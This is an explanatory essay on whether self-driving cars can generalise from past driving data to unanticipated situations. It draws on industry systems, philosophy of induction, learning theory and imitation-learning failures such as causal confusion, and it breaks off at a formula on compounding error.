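# Whether self-driving cars can project from past driving data to unanticipated situations

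## What does a self-driving car learn from past driving, and what counts as unanticipated?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate and brake with no human at the controls. Its software and sensors, together called the driving system, perceive the road, predict what other road users will do and choose the car's path. Such cars already carry the public. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla runs driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). It also sells car owners a version of its driving system that needs an attentive driver.

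A self-driving car learns most of its driving behaviour from records of past driving, rather than from rules engineers wrote by hand. Those records cannot contain everything that will happen on a road. Critics hold that such a system only correlates new inputs with old ones, and so fails when something new happens. Defenders answer that regularities learned on one set of streets carry over to others. The two sides disagree about projection, which means extending a regularity found in observed cases to cases not yet observed.

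### Modular and end-to-end systems

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of separate programs. Perception turns raw sensor output into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts how those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning then generates a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can debug each module separately and replace it without rebuilding the rest. According to the truck developer Torc, the first generation of these systems used machine learning for perception, while people wrote most of the prediction and planning as rules. Nobody could imagine every scenario and code a rule for it, so the vehicles often got stuck where a human would easily have driven on.

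A chain of modules also loses information when one module passes its output to the next. If the perception module passes on only "pedestrian, one metre from the kerb, standing still", the planner never receives the detail that the pedestrian has turned to look at an approaching bus and is leaning forward. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes a second problem, that engineers may tune perception to score well at detecting objects, even though such scores are only weakly related to good planning. End-to-end systems are a response to both problems. In the purest form, a single neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function) takes in sensor data and outputs the driving action. One early example in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action.

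The term "end-to-end" has since come to be used more loosely. In the *Understanding AI* newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov uses it to describe a way of training, whatever the system's architecture. Training measures the error in the final output and sends corrections backwards through the network. If the corrections pass through every module, the system has been trained end-to-end, however many modules it has.

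Waymo's system fits that description. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into objects and learned numerical summaries. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, runs alongside it, draws on Google's Gemini and handles scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law.

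Tesla puts more into one network. Elluswamy described a model that takes in camera video, maps, navigation directions, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. He argues that people cannot write down the trade-offs of driving, which he thinks is full of small value judgements, such as whether to drive through a giant puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Fortune (2025) described the system of Wayve, a British company, in similar terms. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants others to meet also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

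Some self-driving systems still use hand-written rules. The truck company Aurora uses a design that Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, calls proposer-ranker. One stage proposes many manoeuvres that the truck could physically perform, and another ranks them, based mainly on recordings of expert human drivers. Engineers add "invariants", such as a rule against leaving the roadway. Many of these cover events so rare that the expert drivers provide no example or a bad one. Aurora expects that systems their makers call end-to-end will not be end-to-end in practice.

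Outsiders can check little of this. Waymo says its validation layer is "AI-based" and enforces hard constraints, but doesn't say which parts of it are learned. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company revealed "a little more" of its method when it described its architecture in December 2025. *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* (Yoshida) reported that people in the industry were still asking which kind of system it was. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it. Public knowledge of what these cars have learned therefore comes from company talks, research prototypes and the cars' behavior.

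### How the learned parts learn

Supervised learning starts from examples that come with the right answer: this patch of the image is a cyclist, that one is a traffic cone. Given recorded inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, training searches for the network settings $\theta$ that make the average error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer and $L$ measures how far it is from the right one. Imitation learning applies the same procedure to driving itself, with what a human driver did in each recorded situation as the answer. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, states that the network at the core of its supervised product learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans".

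Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of the correct action. The driving system acts, usually in simulation, and receives a reward or penalty for the result. Training then shifts it towards actions that earn more reward. Waymo trains its system this way, with a second model, the Critic, that helps supply the feedback. Waymo (2026) reported that its system had driven billions of miles in simulation. The cars therefore learn from simulated events as well as recorded driving and, through models such as Gemini, from a great deal of material unrelated to cars.

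All these methods tune a system to a training distribution, the range and frequency of situations its data came from. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the system meets in use. The probability of meeting situation $x$, written $P(x)$, may change while the right response to each situation stays the same, as when a car trained mostly by day drives mostly at night. Or the probability that $y$ is the right response to $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$, may change.

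Engineers also ask whether a new case lies between old ones (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation), because errors can be much larger beyond them. For example, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 2 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 12 metres from 50 km/h. A straight line through those two measurements gives 7 metres at 35 km/h, but the car needs 6. At 90 km/h the line gives 26 metres, but the car needs 39.

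With one variable, it is easy to tell whether a new value lies between recorded ones, but a driving system has far more. In Elluswamy's illustration, thirty seconds of video from seven cameras come to roughly two billion units of input, which the network must reduce to two outputs. No moment on the road repeats exactly at that level of detail, and with so many dimensions, nearly every new moment falls outside the region that the recorded ones span. In the literal sense, then, the car is almost always extrapolating. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation becomes useful only for the features that the network extracts from the raw input, such as the gap to a cyclist or the colour of a traffic light. Two scenes that differ in almost every pixel can be close in those features. But the network can also group scenes by the wrong features, as in Elluswamy's example of one that brakes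 because tree branches are shaking.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a related distinction between local and broad generalisation. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new points from a known distribution after sampling it densely. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, extends to situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen, and Chollet's examples of it include a car that can drive itself anywhere.

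A company can open a service without fully solving that harder problem by limiting where the car drives. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker built the system to handle. Under industry standards, a car is Level 4 if it needs no human within its domain, as with Waymo's cars, and Level 5 if it needs none anywhere. Tesla's supervised product is Level 2, which means a person must watch the road throughout. Tesla stresses that the level reflects who is responsible, not technical ability. A domain can exclude snow or motorways because the operator can check for those before a trip, but it can't exclude sudden events such as a mattress falling off the lorry in front.

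### One crossroads, five kinds of novelty

At a city crossroads inside the domain on a dry afternoon, for example, the light is green, a bus stands at its stop, a cyclist rides ahead and two people wait at the kerb. The training data contain thousands of similar scenes.

A loose dog in the lane is a rare event that cameras have recorded many times, though a car's training set may hold few examples or none. Such events make up the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together are not. If ten thousand kinds each occurred once in ten million miles, a fleet would meet one of them every thousand miles on average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenLongTail* that the problem is how the data are collected. Dashboard cameras often record animals and road works, but only from a single forward view, while the driving models need several synchronised views. They built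 a generator to fill in the missing views, used its output to train an existing driving model, and tested the model in simulation on cases such as road works and uncommon vehicles. Before this training, the model collided in 58.8 per cent of runs. Further training with rare-event footage, real or generated, reduced that to zero in the best versions. But training with ten thousand randomly chosen recordings had already reduced it to 11.1 per cent, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only about eighteen scenes.

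A self-driving car might come upon a broken-down bus with its hazard lights flashing, passengers standing in the road, and a cyclist riding towards the car on the wrong side. Each of these is familiar from past driving, but the combination is new. Recording more driving can't cover every such combination, because thirty features that can each be present or absent yield more than a billion of them. To handle a new one, the car needs to have learned responses to the parts that still work when those parts appear together. Developers can simulate some of the missing combinations. Elluswamy, for example, showed an ordinary recorded motorway scene that Tesla's simulator had altered so that a neighbouring car cut in.

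Suppose next that a parade balloon the size of a van breaks loose and rolls across the junction, and that nothing like it appears in the data. Lidar still returns a shape, a position and a speed, and a car can brake for a large moving object that it cannot classify. But geometry is not always enough to choose the right action. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle with clear lanes past it, where the car has room to pass but it may be better to turn round. The company leaves that inference to its vision-language model. Burning vehicles may be missing from a company's driving logs but common in the pictures and text used to train Gemini, so whether a kind of object is unseen depends on which data one counts.

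In the fourth version every object is ordinary again, but a police officer is standing in the junction with a palm raised towards the car. The light is still green. In the recorded driving, a green light almost always goes with driving on, but here the car should stop. More recordings of ordinary green lights would only strengthen the misleading association. The rules of the road have not changed, since officers always outrank signals. A system fails here if it has learned to respond to the light and gives the officer too little weight. Waymo describes scenes where an officer directs traffic by hand as "far outside" its system's standard training data.

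Finally, the same scene could occur at a crossroads in another city, where drivers pull away sooner and leave smaller gaps, and the buses are of a different build. No single event there is odd, but the frequencies behind every prediction the car makes have changed. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted his 2016 warning that a system tried out among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might not cope with New York. Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road-safety regulator, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a model that detects one city's buses may do worse on another's. Elluswamy, however, said that Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first shipped its software there, and he played clips of it backing up on a mountain road to let another car pass. Tesla selected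 the clips, and nobody outside the company has verified the claim about the data.

These kinds of situation overlap. An officer at a green light is a rare but recorded event for a company that has collected a thousand such scenes, and a new city brings new combinations. Separating the kinds is still useful because they call for different remedies. Better data collection helps with the dog but does little for the broken-down bus.

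### New to the data and new to the designers

Chollet's paper distinguishes two senses of "unanticipated". A situation may be one the system has never encountered, or it may also be new to the developers, so that they could not have built in an answer. Aurora's rules show the difference. Its engineers foresaw traffic coming the wrong way down a motorway and wrote an invariant for it, because the recorded driving offered little to learn from. A truck that handles such a vehicle does so because the engineers foresaw the situation, and it may not have projected anything from data.

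A large fleet also records things that no engineer listed. Elluswamy described a Tesla that waited for a line of chickens to cross and then for one straggler, and he thought it hopeless to code what a bird wants to do. Even if the car's behaviour surprised the programmers, the event was not necessarily new to the network, since the training data may have included hundreds of birds on roads.

The hardest situations are those that are missing from the data and that no designer foresaw. They are also the hardest to study, because anyone who writes a test scenario has already foreseen it. Researchers can withhold a scenario from the system, but if the people who wrote it also built the system, the system's success may reflect their preparation.

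### Three claims

People who say that these cars cannot handle the unexpected may be making any of three claims.

The strong claim is that a system that learns correlations cannot project to novel situations at all. Marcus came close to saying this in 2016 when he said that "the systems are just memorizing things". One well-documented success would refute the claim if the situation was missing from the training data and no engineer had written a rule for it. Tesla's arrival in China might be an example, but outsiders cannot inspect the data to check.

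According to the moderate claim, a learned system can project to a new case only if that case resembles old ones in features that the system represents. Marcus said something close to this in the same interview, that results depend on how similar the new data are to the training data. The claim is empty if the only evidence of resemblance is that the car handled the new case. To test it, researchers have to name the relevant features beforehand and then vary them. They also have to justify their choice of features, since any two street scenes are alike in some respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this difficulty into a riddle about induction.

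The weak claim is that the car often copes with new situations, but no one can tell in advance where it will fail. Cummings supports this claim by arguing that developers cannot model every possibility. She notes that a car can drive quite differently on the same road in the morning and in the evening, possibly because the sun has moved. A method that identified failures before they happened would refute the claim, but a long run of successes would not.

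## Can any record of past driving justify a prediction about a new kind of case?

The philosopher David Hume set out the problem of justifying projection in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in 1748. In his example, all the bread of a certain appearance that people have eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. Similarly, cars facing a red light have nearly always stopped, so the next one probably will.

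### Hume's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument in steps. To draw a conclusion about the next loaf from past loaves, a person has to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume asked what could support that assumption and thought there were only two kinds of argument to try.

A demonstrative argument works by pure reasoning, as in geometry, and establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. But we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes, that the next loaf poisons someone or that every driver ignores red lights tomorrow. So demonstration cannot support the assumption. In a probable argument, we infer from experience that the future will resemble the past because it has done so until now. That inference already depends on the assumption, so the argument is circular.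 Hume concluded that people project regularities out of custom rather than reasoning. Someone who has always found heat with flame comes to expect heat on seeing a flame.

Hume did not conclude that people should stop predicting from past experience. He thought habit might even be less prone to error than slow deduction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he also gave rules for judging causes and effects, and accepted that a single careful experiment could establish a cause. Scholars still dispute whether he meant to call induction unjustified or only to describe how the mind works. On either reading, his argument is about what supports a prediction and does not settle how often predictions come true.

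Training a self-driving car raises the same problem. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, argues that most supervised learning is a form of simple enumeration, which infers that the next case will turn out as past cases did. The car's predictions therefore depend on Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past.

One modern reply to Hume argues that induction is the best option available, without trying to show that it is reliable. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, take this reply from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. His method tracks the success of $m$ competing ways of predicting, gives more weight to those that have succeeded more often, and predicts the weighted average. After $n$ rounds, its success rate falls short of the best competitor's by at most $1.78\sqrt{\ln m/n}$, whatever events occur. With ten competitors and ten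 thousand rounds, the shortfall is under three percentage points. This is a real answer to Hume, but it does little to justify a car's prediction at an unfamiliar junction. If all ten competitors would drive into the junction, so would their average, and the guarantee covers a long run of predictions, not the first encounter with something new.

### Goodman's riddle and the hidden officer

Someone who grants that the future will resemble the past still has to say in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this as a separate problem in 1955. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, Goodman accepted that nobody can prove a prediction about the future. He asked why people treat some generalisations, which he called projectible, as legitimate conjectures and reject others with the same support.

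His example uses an invented word, "grue." An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that time.

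*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how Goodman could answer the objection that "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions a time. He could add a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue before the time and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the time to define "green". *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes the preference for the simplest explanation as learning theory's answer to Goodman. But what counts as simple also depends on the language a person starts with, as Goodman replied and as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) repeats.

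The driving version needs no invented words. At a junction with a green light, a police officer raises a palm and the car stops. Here are two rules it might have learned from recordings of such scenes:

- The binding rule: a stop signal from an officer binds until the officer releases you.
- The visibility rule: a stop signal from an officer binds while the officer is visible.

If the officer stays in view in every recording, both rules fit all of them. Then a truck pulls up and blocks the view. Under the binding rule the car waits, and under the visibility rule it drives into the junction. A million more recordings with the officer in plain sight would support both rules equally. (A driverless car did have a collision at an intersection directed by police in May 2026, but the example here only illustrates the logic.)

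One recording with a truck in it would be enough to choose between these two rules, but not between the binding rule and a rule that the signal lapses after two minutes. However many recordings a company collects, some rules will give the same results for all of them but different results for the next case.

Simplicity does not decide between the two rules either. A person would find the binding rule simpler, because an order stays in force until someone withdraws it. For a network that chooses its action from the current camera images, the visibility rule is simpler, because the binding rule requires it to remember someone it can no longer see. A network with no memory could not represent the binding rule at all. The moderate claim, that a system can project to cases that resemble old ones, faces the same difficulty. The scene with the truck resembles both the recordings in which officers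 hold up traffic and the recordings of green lights with no officer present, so somebody, or something in the design, has to settle which resemblance matters.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a theorem that makes a similar point about learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal, and their arithmetic carries over to the officer. Suppose a car knows three yes-or-no facts: whether the light is green, whether an officer has stopped the car and not yet released it, and whether an officer is in view. That makes eight possible situations, and 256 possible rules for answering "stop" or "go" in each. The recordings cover six of the situations. They leave out the two in which an officer has stopped the car and is now out of view. Four of the 256 rules fit the recordings:

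| Rule | Officer hidden, light green | Officer hidden, light red |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | stop | stop |
| Visibility rule | go | stop |
| Reversed-light rule | stop | go |
| Always-go-when-hidden rule | go | go |

If each of the four rules is equally likely to be the true one, it makes no difference which one the car learns. It will get both new situations right in one case out of four, both wrong in one, and one right and one wrong in the other two. Its average error is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

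Wolpert's theorem generalises this to any algorithm $A$ that chooses between two answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\sim\mathcal{U},\,S\sim\mathcal{D}^n}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a learning situation, which completely specifies which cases occur and what the right answers are. $S$ is a training sample of $n$ cases from it, and $L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S}$ is the error on cases outside the sample. $\mathcal{U}$ gives every learning situation equal weight. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his view, choosing the candidate that scores best on held-back data has no more formal justification than choosing the one that scores worst.

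Wolpert's result depends mostly on the equal weighting. Under that weighting, every unseen case is fifty-fifty however much the learner has already seen, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who called this a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to justify a different weighting, though he didn't claim that algorithms perform equally well in the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has to justify the equal weighting too.

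A weaker result holds without the weighting. Any algorithm that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, the set of assumptions that leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald then point out that many standard methods take in two things, the data and a model that a person has chosen. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, starts from a set of candidate rules $\mathcal{F}$ and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. For a finite set, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

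$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}$$

With 256 rules and ten thousand training cases, this comes to 1.7 percentage points, and with a trillion rules it is only 3.7. The reverse method, picking the rule with the most training errors, approaches the worst rule in the set. So there is a good reason, relative to the chosen set, to prefer picking the rule with the fewest training errors. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the same limit, that a method can be justified relative to a model but no model has an absolute justification.

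This is a convincing reply to Wolpert, but it gives less assurance about novel situations than it may seem to. The guarantee assumes that test cases come from the training distribution, and it counts familiar cases along with new ones. If a truck hides an officer at one junction in a million, a car that drives into the junction every time this happens adds only one in a million to its error rate, so it can still satisfy the guarantee. Wolpert's measure, which leaves out cases already seen, is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a car can handle the unexpected.

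Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that separating the method from the model is contentious in deep learning, which uses large neural networks. An engineer who chooses a network's size, inputs and training procedure has chosen a bias, but nobody has written it down as a list of assumptions about roads.

### Local facts instead of a universal rule

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks it was a mistake to search for a universal rule of induction. He summarizes his view as "All induction is local," meaning that an inductive inference is justified by facts about its particular subject. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton 2003) compares two inferences of the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Although their form is the same, the first inference is secure and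 the second is weak, because the materials differ. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

As with bismuth and wax, some driving records support predictions about new cases better than others. A car's braking distance on a few stretches of dry asphalt is a fair guide to its braking distance on the next, because similar surfaces grip tyres in similar ways. The gap that drivers leave when they pull out in one city is a poor guide to the gap in another, because drivers have different habits. In the officer example, a fact about policing supports the binding rule but not the visibility rule. A police signal is an order, and it still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer who gave it. A person can know this without having seen a recording of a hidden officer.

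On Norton's account, such facts justify an inference whether or not the person drawing it knows them. If that is right, a network can project correctly without understanding policing, as long as it has learned the binding rule and the rule is true where the car drives. But the people who decide whether to open a service in a new city need to know which facts they are relying on.

Critics reply that the facts that license an induction need inductive support of their own, and so on without end. Norton (2021), in *The Problem of Induction*, answers that this support comes from other findings of ordinary science, not from ever more general principles. The conservation of energy, for instance, draws support from mechanics, chemistry and the study of heat and electricity, and supports them in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this defeats the sceptic. Norton's answer is also more persuasive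 for energy than for driving habits, because no comparable body of science supports a claim about how motorists in one city respond to a raised palm.

Other critics deny that local facts are enough to justify an induction. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton but reports a challenge from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who looks for inductions that seem rational even though nobody knows the background facts. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disputes about induction depend on "normative judgments" about its standards and aims. Driving supports this to some extent, because how confident a car should be before it enters a junction depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, and no fact about the junction settles that.

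### What a guarantee looks like when the roads change

Learning theorists have worked out what they can still promise when test cases come from somewhere new. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule $h$ that a system has learned in a source domain $S$ and applies in a target domain $T$. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_S,\mathcal{D}_T)+\lambda$$

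The left side is the error rate in the target domain. The source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the share of cases the rule gets wrong in the old domain. Engineers can estimate it from labelled recordings.

The divergence, $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, measures how far apart the two domains are for a learner restricted to the set of rules $\mathcal{H}$. Any two rules in the set disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates across all pairs. It can be estimated using examples from both domains without the right answers. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and if it does little better than chance, they take the divergence to be small. With a finite number of examples, the bound has an additional term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number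 grows.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the set achieves. If no rule works well in both domains, $\lambda$ is large and the bound is weak.

To see how the terms behave in the officer example, suppose the set contains only the binding rule and the visibility rule, and consider only junctions where the light is green and an officer has stopped the car. The officer is always in view in the source, but a truck hides the officer one time in five in the target. Both rules have a source error of zero. They never disagree in the source and disagree in 20 per cent of target cases, so half the divergence is 0.2. The binding rule is right in both places, so $\lambda$ is zero. The bound is therefore 20 per cent for either rule. The visibility rule has exactly that error rate in the target, while the binding rule makes no errors.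 The bound is correct for both rules, but an engineer can't use it to decide which one the car should follow.

The value of $\lambda$ was known only because the example stipulated the right action when the officer is hidden. Without that information, a car could fail completely even if the other terms were zero. If a raised palm from an officer meant "come forward" in another country, camera images from its junctions might still look just like those at home, so both the divergence and the source error would be zero. The car would do the wrong thing every time, because any rule that reads the gesture correctly in one country misreads it in the other. Someone still has to supply the right response, because images show only what the situations look like.

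*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating this last term usually requires some labelled data from the target domain. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes stronger guarantees that depend on assuming the right response to each input is the same in both domains, but unlabelled images can't confirm that assumption either.

Engineers can shrink the divergence by training a network to describe both places in the same terms, but the network may then discard information the car needs. One well-known method trains a network's features until a second network cannot tell which domain an example came from. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that the best joint error with those features was much higher than with the features of an ordinary pretrained image network. In the officer example, a system could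 make the new junctions look familiar by discarding whatever distinguishes a junction with a hidden officer from one with no officer.

Before its cars operate in a new city, a company can send people to drive there and use recordings of their driving as labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to combine a small amount of labelled target data with a large amount of source data. The more weight the target data get, the less the distance between the domains matters. A company cannot do this for a kind of event that nobody has recorded. The weak claim, that no one can tell in advance where a car will fail, therefore has a precise basis, because the bound contains a quantity that people cannot measure until they have labelled cases of the new kind. They can still have good reasons to expect that quantity to be small. For example, Ben-David and colleagues expect a spam filter to carry over to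 a new user because users generally agree on what spam is, which is the kind of local fact Norton describes.

### Human drivers face the same argument

Hume's argument applies to a human driver's expectations just as it does to a network's, because even a person who has held a licence for thirty years has seen a finite number of junctions. Spelda and Stritecky argue more generally that whether a human or a machine draws an inference makes no difference to its justification. They add that the machine's inference rests on a human one, because the people who deploy a model have to assume that the world it enters will resemble their test data.

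Hume's argument therefore cannot support the strong claim that systems which learn correlations, such as self-driving cars, cannot project to novel situations at all. If it did, it would show the same of every human driver. It also cannot show that self-driving cars drive as well as people, because one driver can crash far more often than another even if neither can answer Hume's argument.

Any difference between human drivers and self-driving cars here has to come from their assumptions and from whether those assumptions are true of roads. A driver who has never seen a truck hide an officer knows from a lifetime of experience that things continue to exist when out of sight, and knows what an order is. It therefore seems obvious to the driver that the officer's order still applies. But Norton thinks that people are naturally rather poor at induction and see patterns where there are none.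 He suggests that they survive because they tend to exaggerate threats and because most of their mistakes can be corrected. A driver who stops for an imaginary hazard usually loses only a few seconds, though someone following too closely may hit the car from behind.

Driving systems rely on assumptions too, and some of them suit roads well. Software that tracks a cyclist behind a parked van relies on the fact that objects persist and move continuously. A system that responds to similar images with similar actions will be right most of the time, but it will fail when a small detail, such as a person's raised palm, changes what the car should do. A system that decides from the last few seconds of video relies on the assumption that nothing earlier matters, which holds on an open motorway but may not hold at a junction where an officer gave an order a minute ago.

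Companies can also choose roads that fit their assumptions. A narrow operational design domain keeps the target close to the source, and the operator can check some of the local facts before carrying passengers. Aurora's hand-written rules make a few assumptions explicit, so engineers can read and question them. The assumptions inside a trained network are harder to find. Engineers can't tell from its record on ordinary junctions whether it has learned the binding rule or the visibility rule, but they could find out by parking a truck in front of an officer on a test track.

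## Why can a system that predicts past driving well still drive badly?

Engineers can test an imitation learner by checking whether it chooses the same actions as the human driver in recordings it wasn't trained on. A network that does very well on this test can still drive badly on an ordinary trip, because its own driving can create unfamiliar situations. One way this happens is causal confusion, in which the network relies on a cue that accompanies the driver's action but doesn't cause it. Another is compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the car into positions that the recordings don't contain, where it makes larger mistakes.

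### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. Two identical networks learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

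An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule can score so well. Suppose the driver brakes a tenth of the time, in stretches of three seconds, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. Every 300 pictures then include one stretch of 30 pictures of braking. The light comes on one picture after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one picture after the driver releases it. A network that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver in two pictures out of 300, so it is right 99.3 per cent of the time. On the road, the network never brakes, because the light it relies on comes on only after the car has started braking.

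New recordings of human driving do not expose the fault, because the dashboard light still comes on when the driver brakes. The relationship breaks only when the network takes over and its own actions determine what the dashboard shows. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and turns on the light.

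The dashboard story is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari video games. Some networks received the ordinary input. Others also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Despite the extra information, these networks needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves on new demonstrations better than the other network did, but scored lower when it played.

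They found the same pattern in a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues had run in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received the car's recent path and the other did not:

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

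The collision counts varied so widely that the difference between them is weak evidence, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion. A car's recent path is useful information that human drivers also use, but a system can rely on it as a shortcut because a car that was slowing a moment ago is usually still slowing. De Haan and colleagues, not Wang and colleagues, attributed the result to causal confusion.

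Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs influence the expert. If the input has $n$ separate features, each one either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They train a single network that can act on any of these sets while ignoring the other features. To choose between the sets, they either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the resulting policies disagree most, or let the policies act and see which earn the most reward.

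On the two control tasks, letting the candidates act identified the true causes within tens of attempts. It also restored most of the lost performance in the Atari games, where asking the expert did not work. However, the method needs inputs divided into separate features, and camera images are not divided this way. De Haan and colleagues used a second network to compress each game screen into 30 to 50 numbers, and they acknowledged that they had validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings. Letting the candidates drive a car could cause crashes, so it would have to be done in simulation or on a closed track.

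### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports causal confusion in a more realistic setting, the driving simulator CARLA. The networks learned from an automated expert with perfect knowledge of one simulated town. Their inputs were a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, because most stops are at red lights or behind other cars. The networks therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some of them stopped and never set off again, even when nothing was in the way. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

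More data from the same town could make the problem worse. In a new, empty town with unfamiliar weather, a network trained on ten hours of driving ran out of time on 4 per cent of trips, while one trained on a hundred hours did so on 42 per cent. In the training town, they completed 97 and 96 per cent of trips respectively, so a test there would not have shown the difference. In the new town under familiar weather, the network with more data ran out of time less often. Over repeated training runs, however, Codevilla and colleagues found that stalling generally became more common as the data grew. They explain that extra hours of driving mostly add more of the most common behaviour, and variety does not grow fast enough to balance it.

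Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image alone reduced the problem. This pushed it to pick up visible signs of whether a car should be moving, such as free road ahead or the colour of a traffic light, and to depend less on the speedometer. In the empty new town with new weather, the share of completed trips rose from 66 to 90 per cent, though some cars still got stuck.

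### How small errors grow

A network can respond to all the right causes and still be slightly inaccurate. Suppose it steers a few centimetres too far left. The next image then shows the road from a position that a careful human driver would rarely occupy, so the network has had little practice in responding to it and is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

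$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

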